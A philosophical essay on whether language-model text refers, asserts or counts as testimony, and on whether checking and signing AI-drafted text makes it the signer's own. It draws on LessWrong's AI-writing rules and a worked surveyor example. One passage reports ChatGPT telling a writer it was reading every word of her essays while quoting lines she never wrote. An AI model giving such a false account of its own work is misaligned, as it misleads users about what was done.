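Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, agree with Putnam about the ant but doubt that a language model is in the same position. They imagine ants at a picnic forming the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" just as a student called Luke texts you the same words. Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and it wrongly credited him with Kurt Gödel's proof. Luke has said something false about Peano. If his beliefs determined whom he was talking about, he would have said something true about Gödel. The name refers to Peano because the chain of uses that reached Luke goes back to Peano, as on Kripke's account of names. Similarly, people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm".

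A model trained on the sentence that Luke read seems to have the same link to Peano. Sceptics had argued that a model receives only the forms of words, and that form alone can't connect a word to the world. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that these forms come with a history of use, which can connect them to things even if the user doesn't know that history.

Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that a model's words refer. Kripke required that a person who picks up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen think this intention must be undemanding, since small children have it, and they leave open whether models have it too. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever dropped the requirement in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). On their view, a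 system's word can refer to whatever was the dominant causal source of the information the system received with the word in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer dominates the training text, a model that tells another Muhammad his credit score will be talking about the boxer. This is a serious problem for a theory on which a name has one source across all the training text, but not for one on which the relevant source depends on the conversation.

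Putnam considered whether his machine might inherit reference from its programmers, who had seen apples. He thought the link too weak, because the machine would go on talking in the same way if every apple disappeared. But many people would fail that test. Someone who has only read about elms might go on discussing them after disease had killed every one, and would still be talking about elms. Other members of the community would notice the loss, and on an inheritance view the community makes the word refer to the trees. Many current models are also less isolated than Putnam's machine, since they can take in photographs and search results.

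Even if the model's words do refer, it doesn't follow that the model means anything by them. Millière and Buckner note in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) that being able to refer doesn't entail having intentions to assert, persuade or deceive. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether the model's words refer, not whether the model itself does. In the model's copy of the note, "sail" can be about sailing even if the model wasn't trying to tell the daughter anything. In Grice's terms, the inheritance argument supports sentence meaning but does not establish speaker's meaning.

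### Facts and definitions

Language models have revived the literary quarrel. Ted Underwood, in *The Empirical Triumph of Theory* (2023), argues that their success supports theories on which meaning is collective and not something that individuals put into words. Leif Weatherby develops a similar idea in his book *Language Machines* (2025). As Henry Farrell explains in *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author* (2025), Weatherby thinks the models show that a system of signs can generate new language from the relations among the signs, with no intention behind it and no contact with the world. Weatherby still gives intention a role, saying that a model can write poetry but only a person can write a poem, because a poem unites poetry with an intention. David Gunkel, in *AI Signals the Death of the Author* (2025), welcomes the author's loss of authority as freeing for readers.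 *Does Writing have a Future?* looks for a way to write about models without logocentrism, roughly the assumption that writing gets its meaning from something behind it, such as a speaker's thought.

Siraganian is worried about the law. She objects to Ronald Collins and David Skover's argument in *Robotica* (2018) that American free speech law should protect what computers produce because the people who receive it find it meaningful and useful. By that standard, she says, if a voice assistant answered every question with a conspiracy theory, its answers would be protected speech as long as the average user found them useful. Her worry is reasonable, but she doesn't need Knapp and Michaels to support it, because a sentence can have a meaning in English without being anybody's speech.

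In a recent exchange in the online journal *nonsite*, Michaels repeated that every critic is in practice dealing with the author's intention. Bewes, in *What if?*, replies that intentions contribute to a work's meaning but don't determine it. He cites Toni Morrison, who found the history of Black Americans in works by Poe, Cather and Hemingway regardless of what those writers intended. Bewes suspects that Michaels could stretch "intention" to cover such findings too, but then hardly anyone would disagree with him. Jensen Suther, in *The Dead End of Intentionalism*, accepts that all reading is for intention, but adds that people can fail to do what they intend. For example, a man who sets out to be kind to a rival might pay him ambiguous compliments and smirk. Katz (2023), in *Presence in Language Learning Models*, writes that a teacher may see that an essay stitches together academic-sounding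 phrases to satisfy an assignment, though the student wouldn't recognise that as her intention. If people can find their own intentions this hard to recognise, identifying meaning with intention settles fewer disputes than it first seems to.

Some of the disagreement about models is factual. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model represents "bat" by the same vector, or list of numbers, whether the word refers to the animal or the equipment, so nothing inside the model could select one meaning. This is true only of the vector that the model starts with. As Stone and Stojnić explain, the model then recalculates the vector from the surrounding words. When "racket" appears near "tennis" and "serve", training pushes its vector away from the one for "racket" meaning a noise. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that models learn only to predict tokens, but segyges points out in *polly wants a better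 argument* that developers also train them on the results of running code and automated theorem provers. None of this proves that models have intentions. Stone and Stojnić doubt that they do, because training rewards outputs that people rate highly, whatever claim those outputs express.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "meaning". Suppose a chatbot produces the sentence "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." Stone and Stojnić would call it meaningful and true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say it has only "ersatz" meaning, which readers give it by pretending that a competent speaker produced it. But they agree that readers will take it to be about the animal and can learn something from it. Both pairs doubt that the chatbot intended to say so. Underwood (2021) had noticed the same problem with the word in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a much-cited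 critique of language models by Emily Bender and colleagues. The paper defines meaning as grounded in communicative intent, so by its definition a model without such intent produces no meaning, but scholars in historical disciplines often use the word more widely.

Stone and Stojnić give a practical reason to prefer the wider use. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT whether it was really reading the essays she had sent it. It replied "I am actually reading them—every word" and quoted lines she had never written. The obvious complaint is that the reply was false, and a reply can be false only if it means something. Whether it was also a lie is a separate question, because a lie requires someone who tells it.

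## Is anyone testifying when a language model writes?

Amanda Guinzburg knew that ChatGPT's answer was false because she had written the essays it misquoted. Readers seldom have such direct knowledge. Most of what people know about distant countries, the past and each other's lives they learned from other people, and they could not check much of it. Whether they can rely on a model's sentences in the same way depends on what makes it reasonable to believe what someone tells them.

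### Evidence and assurance

On one account, a speaker's words are evidence like any other. Suppose a station employee tells you that the last train has gone. If employees say this 90% of the time when it is true and 5% of the time when it is false, hearing it multiplies the odds that the train has gone by 18 (0.90 / 0.05). In general, hearing a source say p multiplies the odds of p by P(the source says p | p is true) / P(the source says p | p is false). The source need not be a person, and a departure board may well have a higher ratio than the employee.

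Richard Moran, in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), argues that this leaves out what a speaker does when she tells someone something. She gives an assurance, offering her statement as a reason to believe it and taking responsibility for its truth. Her statement is this kind of reason only because she presents it as one, whereas a footprint is evidence whatever anybody intends. Edward Hinchman, in *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005), similarly describes telling as an invitation to trust the speaker. Their accounts help explain why people feel slighted when a listener will believe them only after looking up their record. They also explain why, if the train had not gone, you can ask the employee why she said it had, while with a faulty board you would have to look for whoever maintains it.

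The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objected that an eavesdropper, who has received no assurance from the employee, seems able to conclude just as safely that the train has gone. An assurance from an employee who is always wrong is also useless as a guide to trains, so taking responsibility can't replace being reliable. But an eavesdropper who misses a train because of an overheard remark has less reason to complain than the passenger who asked, and the evidence account doesn't explain that difference.

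Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, borrows two terms from the philosopher Edward Craig. An *informant* tells people things, while an *indicator* is something people can infer things from, as they tell the time from a clock. On the evidence account, a model can be a source if it is a good enough indicator. The assurance account requires an informant, somebody who answers for the claim.

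How well a model's output indicates the truth depends on the topic. In *Authorship and ChatGPT*, Van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker (2024) think it gullible to believe ChatGPT without independent evidence that it is reliable on the subject, though they accept that such evidence can exist and cite an early study that found its medical answers mostly accurate. The model's copy of the condolence note is poor evidence even as an indicator. Given the brief "condolences, father, sailing", the model would have been about as likely to write "he taught me to sail" if the father had only ever taken the friend out as a passenger, so the sentence adds almost no evidence beyond the brief.

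### Can a model assert anything?

To give an assurance, a speaker has to make an assertion, and philosophers disagree about whether models can. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) gives three reasons to think they might. Chatbots are often informative, which is largely why people keep using them. They also switch between stating facts and telling stories, and users complain of "hallucination" when a model presents a falsehood as fact, but not when it makes things up in a story they asked for. And when a user challenges a statement, a chatbot will usually defend it, explain it or withdraw it, much as a person would.

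In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for a system to make assertions: its outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement, because its outputs only have to be probable. Further training for correctness may fix that, but Butlin and Viebahn argue that people still can't sanction the model.

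Their reason is that sanctioning takes more than feedback. Williams and Bayne explain that people must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. People do track how reliable chatbots are, and developers use human ratings to adjust them, so a model might satisfy the first two conditions. To show that these aren't enough, Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button that users press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to complaints, but it seems absurd to say that the users have punished it or that its readings are assertions. They suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something for a loss of credibility to be bad for it, and they saw little reason to think that the models of the time met either condition.

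Williams and Bayne draw a milder conclusion from the same facts. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today has only some of an adult speaker's abilities, and has those only in part. They call what she does proto-assertion and think that chatbots do it too, with a different mix of abilities. The thermometer doesn't, because it can't explain its readings or switch to telling stories. Proto-assertion describes these abilities well, since understanding comes in degrees, but it doesn't give readers the assurance they were looking for. A parent can learn from "zoo!" where the child went, but wouldn't hold her responsible if the answer were wrong.

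Van Woudenberg and colleagues are stricter, arguing that ChatGPT's texts have no author unless someone adopts them. They point out that people name an author to keep a record of that person's work, ask for explanations, give praise or blame, judge how seriously to take a text, and settle who owes or receives compensation, and they argue that none of this works with ChatGPT. They use the philosopher William Alston's account of assertion, under which a speaker must be open to blame if the claim is false. ChatGPT has more than once produced the sentence "The capital of The Netherlands is Rotterdam", but on this account it has never asserted it. Similarly, if a student asks ChatGPT to promise that its rewrite of an essay will be clearer, and it agrees and delivers, it hasn't kept a promise, because it was never under an obligation.

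Van Woudenberg and colleagues also make a weaker argument, which starts from the popular theory that people should assert only what they know. They think ChatGPT is right only by luck, because it would have repeated falsehoods if its training text had contained them. But a person who grew up with bad textbooks would repeat falsehoods too, and this doesn't stop people who had good textbooks from knowing things.

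Almotahari argues that language models can't make assertions, using "assertion" for the way people pass on knowledge when a conversation goes as it should, which depends on cooperation. A cooperative speaker, in Grice's sense, takes the listener's goal into account and tries to get things right for her. Almotahari calls this discursive respect, and holds that someone who benefits from it in a joint undertaking ought to return it. You owe a person an explanation or an apology if you walk off while they are in the middle of a sentence, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is answering. Almotahari infers that the chatbot can't have had discursive respect for you, or you would have owed it some in return.

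It is doubtful that we can infer what a model lacks from what people owe it. Almotahari accepts that an adult may have discursive respect for a small child without the child owing any in return, so respect doesn't always create an obligation to return it. A model might likewise take a user's goals into account and still be something that nobody can wrong. Almotahari answers that a state which creates no such obligation wouldn't play the role that respect plays between adults. But it isn't clear why passing on knowledge should require a state that plays that role. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller, whom Almotahari criticises, ask why an airport announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, since passengers learn the same thing from both. Almotahari replies that they learn it in different ways, and allows that a reliable model could transmit knowledge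 roughly as macaques do with their calls. So even if the argument succeeds, it rules models out only as informants.

Another approach is to loosen the requirements. Cappelen and Dever predict in *Making AI Intelligible* that theorists will find current accounts of assertion too closely modelled on humans and develop a broader notion that fits machines. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, suggests that users make believe that a chatbot is talking to them and can gain real knowledge by doing so. Either proposal might explain why it feels natural to say "ChatGPT told me", but neither identifies anyone who has to answer for what the chatbot said.

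*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) treats standing as a speaker as a status that people confer by keeping track of who is committed to what, rather than an ability that a system has or lacks. On that view, whether models assert is partly up to people, but changing how they talk would not be enough. Schlangen (2025), discussing a similar account by the philosopher Robert Brandom, points out that breaking a commitment must have consequences, which can range from mild annoyance to loss of freedom. People could attribute commitments to a model, but they would have no way to hold it to them if nothing that happens to the model matters to it.

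### TsviBT's argument

*LLM-generated text is not testimony*, which later influenced the rules of the forum where it appeared, concludes that people shouldn't share a model's text as though someone had written it. TsviBT's argument has four premises.

1. Readers want the thinking behind a text, even more than the words.
2. A person who makes a claim should stake some reputation on it.
3. Readers should be able to question whoever made the claim.
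4. A model's text has nobody behind it who thinks, has a reputation or can answer in the way these require.

TsviBT cares about the thinking behind a text partly because it shows what the writer might go on to say. Even a sentence that is literally wrong can be valuable if the writer was struggling to express something true, because a reader may be able to work out what it was. Readers can't verify most claims, so they also rely on reputation. They remember who has been right about what, and trust one friend on mathematics and another on people's feelings. They can also ask questions to trace a claim to its source. Suppose David is thinking of ostracising Alice because Bob calls her a cheat and Carol calls her a liar. If Bob and Carol both got this from Eve, David has only one witness. TsviBT argues that model text makes such chains harder to find because it turns unsourced claims into something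 that looks like a consensus.

The essay claims that no mind of the relevant kind stands behind the text, which is "said by no one, to no one, for no reason". Its fallback claim is that, even if models do have minds, the text is still not the testimony of the person who posts it.

Several readers objected that the strong claim assumes a disputed metaphysics. One said that anybody who talks to a model can see a thought process behind its words. TsviBT replied that models probably do have the mental states needed for grammar, or for facts such as Baghdad being the capital of Iraq, but lack the deeper processes that create concepts. Another reader asked for an argument, since a model that can also describe Baghdad's history and architecture already seems to have much of the concept. TsviBT pointed to earlier writing on how people learn from few examples and do original science. That argument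 concerns how capable models are, and a model could lack originality and still have beliefs, so the exchange doesn't establish that no one said the text.

The fallback needs no theory of machine minds. As one reader observed, much the same would apply to someone who hired a human ghostwriter to expand a rough draft, but ghostwriters were too expensive for this to become a problem. The assistant's copy of the condolence note shows that this reader is right. The assistant certainly has a mind, but the friend who sends the note unread still hasn't told the daughter about learning to sail. (Whether the friend could make the words their own by reading and signing them is a separate matter.)

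Neither claim covers text that readers can use without trusting anybody, such as the imaginary Collatz counterexample. TsviBT argues against posting such text. If it contains something surprising that you haven't investigated, you don't know enough to post it. If you have investigated it, you could write something better yourself. If nothing in it is surprising, there is no reason to post it. The advice about uninvestigated surprises is good. But someone can check a proof or a table of figures thoroughly without being able to write a better one, and unsurprising text, such as clear instructions, can still be useful to people who don't have it.

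The texts that people argue about are usually part human and part model. Readers of the essay discussed a well-regarded post on the same forum, which its author had generated with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and edited substantially. Some of its sentences were personal, including one beginning "When I was a teenager", and would be worthless if the model had invented them. One reader raised this worry, then looked at the author's original draft and found the sentences there word for word. TsviBT allows for such cases, saying that the objection weakens the more a person changes the text. But the amount of change is a poor measure. The personal sentences were honest testimony because the author had written them from memory, and that would still be true if the model had rewritten everything around them.

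### What newer models change

TsviBT wrote explicitly about models as of 2025, and some of the premises depend on that date more than others. One was that no mind behind the text is investigating anything, so nothing will run experiments, notice contradictions or correct itself. A reader disputed this at the time, describing how GPT-5 had worked through a hard science problem by writing code and fixing its own mistakes. The reader said it only failed to learn from the exchange, because nobody updated its weights afterwards. Models now work for long stretches as agents, carrying out a task over many steps, using tools and looking at the results before going on, so their reports often do have an investigation behind them. TsviBT said in the replies that "investigate" was meant to cover only work that leads to new and interesting concepts, but each new generation of models has made that narrower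 claim harder to defend too.

How much people can learn by questioning a language model about its text now depends on whether they have the record of its work. If an agent has spent hours on an analysis, the person who set the task can ask why it left out a result and check the answer against the record of what it did. Human authors seldom keep such a complete record. But someone who reads only the finished text usually isn't part of that conversation. They can ask the same model in a new conversation, but without the record it can only guess why it wrote what it did.

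An answer is also worth little unless it draws on some knowledge of what happened. If the daughter could ask the model which summer the sailing lesson took place, the reply might be "the summer before you started school", which would be as much an invention as the original sentence.

People expect a speaker who loses an argument to take back the claim and whatever rested on it. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad (2026) tested whether a model would do this by treating its opening position as a set of commitments. He pressed it to use morally loaded terms, then told it to suppose that research had contradicted one of its optimistic premises. The model stayed coherent and could discuss revising its view, but it did not clearly take responsibility for withdrawing it. This was a single philosophical probe, and a developer could probably train a model to retract more cleanly. Better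 retractions would make models easier to argue with, but would not by themselves satisfy Butlin and Viebahn, since the thermometer in their example also corrects itself.

The premise about reputation depends least on what models were like in 2025. Readers can and do track how often a given model is right, but TsviBT's complaint was about the person who posts the text, gets credit when it is right, and says it was only AI output when it is wrong. This gives readers a false picture of that person's reliability, however good the model is.

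### Who would be speaking?

If a model's text were testimony, it would have to be clear whose. The philosopher David Chalmers asks a related question in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. To avoid settling whether models have real beliefs, he says that a system *quasi-believes* something if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer. In a passage that Congdon (2025) quotes in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Chalmers says that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of a flat has quasi-beliefs. The definition still lets him ask which thing has the quasi-beliefs that people notice when they talk to a chatbot.

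Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, go through Chalmers's candidates. The *model* is an abstract function that stays the same throughout a conversation but behaves very differently from one conversation to another. A particular piece of *hardware* is no better, because a company may process successive messages in New York, Texas and California, and each machine handles many conversations at once. A *virtual instance* is the model as it runs in one conversation, whichever machines it runs on. Because some services switch models partway through a conversation, Chalmers prefers the *thread*, a series of processing steps in which each step receives the conversation so far from the previous one.

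Congdon doubts that threads are unified. He expects that text produced by alternating between two companies' models word by word would still read coherently, though he hasn't tried it. A user can also reverse a chatbot's quasi-beliefs in one message by telling it to play a villain. The philosopher Jonathan Birch goes further and calls the lasting conversational partner an illusion, because he thinks little more than the transcript connects one step to the next.

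Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more than the transcript carries over from one token to the next, because the model stores results from processing each token and uses them to predict later ones. In Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than the leading ones, the prediction at the 101st token uses 64,000 links to earlier positions (8 in each of 80 layers, for each of 100 tokens). Beckmann and Butlin think the virtual instance is a strong candidate for what has the mind, and so is the character, or persona, that a model presents. On one view the character is tied to a single conversation, and on another it can recur across many.

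These philosophers are looking for a mind, but a reader who wants an assurance needs someone who can be questioned later and has something to lose. The thread that produced the words ends with the conversation, which the daughter was never part of. The model has a track record, but it will write the opposite for the next user who asks. A character that recurs across conversations fits better, because people come to trust or distrust "Claude" or "ChatGPT" by name. But in the condolence note the model is writing as the friend, not as ChatGPT, and only the friend could answer for that character.

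The company behind a chatbot lasts, has a reputation and can pay damages. The philosopher Philip Nickel argued in 2013 that ultimate responsibility for machine speech lies with people or companies, or else with nobody. He compared the machine to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour. She does the talking, but the request is his. Williams and Bayne object that most chatbot conversations have nobody in the father's position, since no one at the company chose or even saw the sentence the chatbot produced. They accept that the comparison works better for a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines, because the department endorses the fines in advance.

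Even there, they see a difficulty, taken from Butlin and Viebahn. A person who reads out someone else's script only relays it. A spokesperson who is free to choose her words makes her own assertions about what her employer thinks, and people can hold her to them. A chatbot is as free to choose its words as a spokesperson, but people can't hold it to what it says.

Van Woudenberg and colleagues compare the developer to a publisher or a gun manufacturer, who is responsible for making something possible but not for what another person does with it. They call the result an "attributability gap", and say that if ChatGPT produces something offensive, there is nobody to turn to for compensation, not even its developer OpenAI. That goes too far, because a company can owe compensation for a text it did not write. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website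 chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The airline had provided the chatbot to answer customers' questions, so it was responsible for the answers.

No company has done anything similar for the condolence note. The developer offered a tool for writing letters and has never heard of the daughter or her father. If she wants to know which summer the note refers to, she has to ask the friend, who would have to answer from memory and might not know what the note said.

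## Can checking and signing a text make it your own?

Suppose the friend had read the model's condolence note before sending it, found both sentences true and signed it. People often put their names to other people's words. Presidents deliver speeches that speechwriters wrote, managers sign letters that secretaries wrote, and clients sign contracts that only a lawyer could have written. If a president breaks a promise from one of those speeches, people hold the president responsible, not the speechwriter, because the president approved the promise and made it.

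On this endorsement view, a text belongs to whoever believes it and will answer for it. The blogger Mastykarz doesn't mind whether an author typed a text, dictated it, hired a ghostwriter or used a language model, as long as it represents what the author thinks and the author will stand behind it. Mastykarz compares this to software, where a developer who ships code that a model wrote can't blame the AI when it breaks. An idea also doesn't have to start with the person who holds it, since people get most of their ideas from books and conversation. Mastykarz adds that many people with something to say write badly, or are writing in their second or third language, and that readers gain if a model helps these writers say it.

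### Acting through somebody else

For centuries, the law has treated a signature written by an authorised agent as the person's own. *Whether the President May Sign a Bill* (2005), a legal opinion from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, traces the rule to seventeenth-century England. In 1701 an English judge held that a man could authorise someone else to write his name on a bill of exchange, an order to pay money, and that "it is the same as if he had done it himself". But many courts held that a document was void if the agent signed his own name instead, because it was then not the act of the person he represented.

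The rule also stops people from disowning what they have authorised. *A Fountain Pen Come to Life* (Moradi and Levy, 2024) describes how the chef Gordon Ramsay tried to get out of the lease on a London pub by arguing that his father-in-law had forged his signature with an autopen, a machine Ramsay used to sign cookbooks. The judge found that Ramsay had authorised his father-in-law to make contracts for him, so the lease bound Ramsay even though he had neither signed it nor chosen its terms.

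Philosophers call the equivalent in speech *proxy assertion*, in which one party asserts something through another. When a foreign ministry's spokeswoman announces that her government will attend peace talks, the government has said so, even if no minister has seen her exact words. This works only if she has the authority to speak for the government and is using it at the time. If she says the same thing to a friend over dinner, she is only giving her own opinion.

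A spokeswoman speaks and commits the government, whereas a ghostwriter usually only composes the words, as when a speechwriter drafts a speech for a president to give. The president can therefore read the words before accepting them, but a government that speaks by proxy accepts them in advance. People can accept a commitment in advance, as Ramsay did, but they can't acquire a memory that way. Proxy assertion can therefore make them responsible for a claim they don't know to be true. If a friend sends the model's note unread, the condolences do come from the friend, because the friend authorised them. The friend is also answerable for the sentence about sailing, but never passed on any memory of a lesson for that sentence to be based on.

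### Two autopen signatures

A signer who approves the words with full knowledge may still not give readers what they want. Bob Dylan and President Obama both authorised autopen signatures, but only Dylan had to apologise.

In 2011, while Obama was abroad, the machine signed a bill extending the Patriot Act, a surveillance law. Under the Constitution, a president who receives a bill must act as follows: "If he approves he shall sign it". The Office of Legal Counsel had argued that when those words were written, people could sign a document by directing someone else to put their name on it, so a president may do the same. But Blackman (2011), in *In sum, the President’s use of the auto-pen*, quotes an article arguing that it is unconstitutional for a machine or another person to sign a bill outside the president's presence. The dispute is about what "sign" means in the Constitution. Even if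 that article is right, Obama had approved the bill, and the signature accurately recorded his approval.

Dylan's publisher sold 900 copies of his book in the United States with a letter saying that he had "hand signed" each one. When buyers noticed that the signatures matched, the publisher first insisted they were authentic, then admitted they were in "penned replica" form. Dylan explained that vertigo and the pandemic had made signing sessions difficult, and that he had heard signing machines were in use "all the time". He had approved the signatures as fully as Obama had approved his. But the buyers wanted books that Dylan had held and written in, as Moradi and Levy point out, and approving of something afterwards does not make it true that you did it.

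A person can delegate a signature when it stands for a decision, but not when its value depends on the person having made it by hand. The same distinction applies to sentences. Signing "I accept your offer" commits the signer whoever drafted it, but signing "I have read your manuscript twice" doesn't make the claim true if the signer has read the manuscript only once.

Readers may also take a signature to certify things not stated in the text, such as who chose the words. The investor Paul Graham, quoted by Willison (2026), says he has never knowingly finished reading an email signed by a person but written by an AI, because it "feels like being lied to". The sender may believe every sentence in the email, so any deception is about who chose the words, and depends on what the recipient expects. People don't feel cheated by a president's speechwriter, because they know that presidents have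 them. Unlike Dylan's buyers, who had a written guarantee, Graham has only an expectation, which may fade as more people write with models.

### What a signer can overlook

The endorsement view assumes that people who read a draft carefully will notice where it departs from what they think. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts this. In a July 2026 post, which Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* excerpts, he argues that nodding along to a text is very different from producing one. One reason is that it is easy to let a nearly right word stand when it is already on the page, whereas someone writing from scratch has to look for a word. The other is that even experts don't know everything that shapes their choice of words. A philosopher who would have written "suggests" may accept "implies" without realising that she would have put it differently,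 and her readers will get a slightly different message.

A signer can guard against the first problem by asking of each sentence, "Would I have said that?" Careful reading helps less with the second problem, because the signer doesn't know what to look for. How much this matters depends on the text. Confusing "suggests" with "implies" can make a philosophical argument wrong, but a letter confirming a delivery date doesn't depend on such distinctions.

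Schwitzgebel also compares the model with an expert who writes well. But people in a hurry, or writing in a foreign language, settle for approximate words, and they may recognise the word they couldn't find when they see it in a draft. One reader of the Daily Nous piece similarly said that the better models are rather good at grasping what people wanted to say but didn't quite manage to. Choosing every word themselves may take such writers further from what they mean.

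A model can also alter claims that the signer did write. Suppose a surveyor writes to a couple buying a house, "I expect the roof to last about two more winters." She asks a model to polish the letter, and it returns "The roof has at least two winters of useful life left." The revision turns her estimate into something close to a guarantee, but it reads so much like the original that she may not notice the difference until the couple ask why she is so sure.

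The forum LessWrong, where TsviBT's essay appeared, gave this as one reason for the new rules it adopted in 2026. According to the post announcing the change, models that edit a text often add qualifiers and swap words in ways that change its meaning, and writers miss the changes because they skim prose that is typical of a model. The post gives no figures for how often this happens, so it is best read as the moderators' observations. Writers can partly avoid the problem. One commenter asks models only for suggestions and types in by hand any that seem right, and someone agreed in a reply that this differs from accepting the model's edited version.

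### Standing by a text

LessWrong's 2025 rules required writers to vouch for everything in a text they had written with a model's help. The 2026 rules instead asked them to mark off any text that a model had written or substantially revised. Neel Nanda, who researches how language models work internally, objected. He often dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini with samples of his past writing, and edits the output until he is happy with it. He read the rules as requiring him to label several of his most popular posts as a model's work, and he expected readers to skip posts with that label. He suggested letting authors choose from a range of tags showing how much help they had used.

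Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, replied that a tag saying "50% AI written" would achieve almost nothing. Posts on the forum are full of remarks such as "I was surprised by X" or "Y felt off to me", and a model that writes these has made up the experience. Habryka thought editing could seldom turn such a passage into real testimony. Nanda asked whether it would be enough to say that he stood by a piece as much as if he had written it himself, and added that he would cut any false testimony the model had put in. Habryka said he used roughly this standard himself, but had been surprised by how badly people judge whether they meet it.

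The two men largely agreed on the standard but disagreed about whether to trust writers who say they have met it. Habryka has read a great many submissions, which gives his doubt some weight. However, he is more likely to notice heavy assistance when it has gone wrong, and may miss posts whose authors used a model well. Nanda's posts are an example, since all four that he linked scored zero on the forum's AI detector. Habryka told Nanda that he hadn't been thinking of transcription, which was a different use, and that light editing afterwards was fine.

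Another writer in the discussion sincerely endorsed assisted drafts and later rejected them. They were two-thirds of the way through a long series of posts, which they dictated, had Claude clean up and then edited by hand, and they hadn't noticed the model adding or omitting points. When they later reread the drafts, they found them basically useless and began rewriting everything. They mostly blamed their own dictation. Because they already understood the ideas, they hadn't noticed that hardly anyone else would be able to follow the text. This supports Habryka's view that people misjudge assisted drafts, but the writer misjudged whether the text was clear, not whether it said what they believed, and people also misjudge the clarity of prose they type themselves.

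### From a spelling correction to a one-line prompt

Whether signers can truthfully vouch for a claim depends on what the model supplied and what they did with it. The surveyor makes three claims in her letter: some roof tiles are cracked, she expects the roof to last about two more winters, and she was surprised by how damp the loft was.

If a program only corrects the spelling in her letter, she can vouch for all of it, including its wording and how much confidence it expresses. The same is true if she dictates the letter to transcription software and checks for misheard words. With Nanda's method, the model may also revise the text where she changed her mind, move points to better places and reword clumsy phrases. She can still say that every claim is hers and that her surprise was real, but not that she chose every word.

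Next, suppose she writes the letter and asks for comments. If she types in the changes she agrees with, she has at least considered each one, and can vouch for the claims as before. If the model rewrites whole paragraphs and she accepts them together, she needs to compare them with her original before she can vouch for them. Reading the new version alone may not be enough, because "at least two winters" looks reasonable until she sees what it replaced.

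She might instead give the model her notes, "cracked tiles, damp loft, two winters", and have it write the letter. The facts are still hers, but the model has to connect them, and it may write "The cracked tiles have let water into the loft." That claim isn't in her notes, and the damp could be condensation. She can vouch for the sentence only if she has grounds for the diagnosis, which may mean going back up the ladder to check. If the model has added that the damp surprised her, she has to delete the remark unless it's true.

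At the far end, she types "survey letter, old house, bad roof" and gets a full page. Almost every detail comes from the model, so she has to check each one against what she saw. Even perfect checking is much better at catching false statements than at revealing missing ones. If the chimney leans but the model didn't mention it, nothing on the page will remind her of it. If she had written the letter herself, she would probably have gone back through the house in her mind and might have remembered the chimney. She can truthfully say that every sentence is correct, but not that the letter contains what she thought the buyers should know. One LessWrong moderator considers this kind of vouching more important than false statements about the writer's experiences, because people who post a text imply that each statement in it is worth reading.

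Where a text falls on this scale depends on the work done after the first prompt as well as on the prompt's length. If the surveyor spends the next hour correcting the draft, adding the chimney and arguing about the damp, the letter is closer to one she dictated. If she signs the page unread, she can vouch only that she sent it. The buyers could still hold her to it, as the court held Ramsay to his lease, but they wouldn't learn from it what a surveyor thought of the roof.

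The friend who reads the model's condolence note has an easier job, because there are only two sentences to check and the friend knows first-hand whether each is true. If both are, the friend can sign the note and will then be telling the daughter about the sailing lesson. Even so, the friend could approve something inaccurate. The brief mentioned sailing but no particular day, so if the father taught the friend over a whole summer, "the day he taught me to sail" is the model's approximation. And if the daughter writes back that she is touched the friend found such lovely words, the friend must either tell her about the model or let her believe something false.

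## If an argument is sound, why should its author matter?

The daughter has to take the friend's word for the sailing lesson, whoever drafted the note. But an argument gives readers reasons they can assess for themselves. Philosophers call an argument *sound* if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. The conclusion of a sound argument is true even if the author is a liar, a child or a language model. However, readers don't start out knowing which arguments are sound, and the author's identity may help them find out.

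### The case for ignoring the author

Logic textbooks warn against the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a claim just because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that he got the idea of benzene's ring structure from a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. That would be a poor reason to reject the idea, since chemists have confirmed it in other ways. The ad hominem fallacy is similar, but it involves rejecting a claim because of who is making it. If a landlord argues that rent control reduces the supply of housing, his financial interest is a reason to check his figures carefully, but it doesn't make them wrong.

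Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and AI, claimed, in terms of probability, that argument screens off authority. He imagined a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who make equally surprising claims about rocks. A listener, Arthur, thinks the geologist is 90% likely to be right and the boy 10%. Both then present full, equally good technical cases, and the references check out. If Arthur knows enough to follow the arguments, the geologist now has at most a minor advantage.

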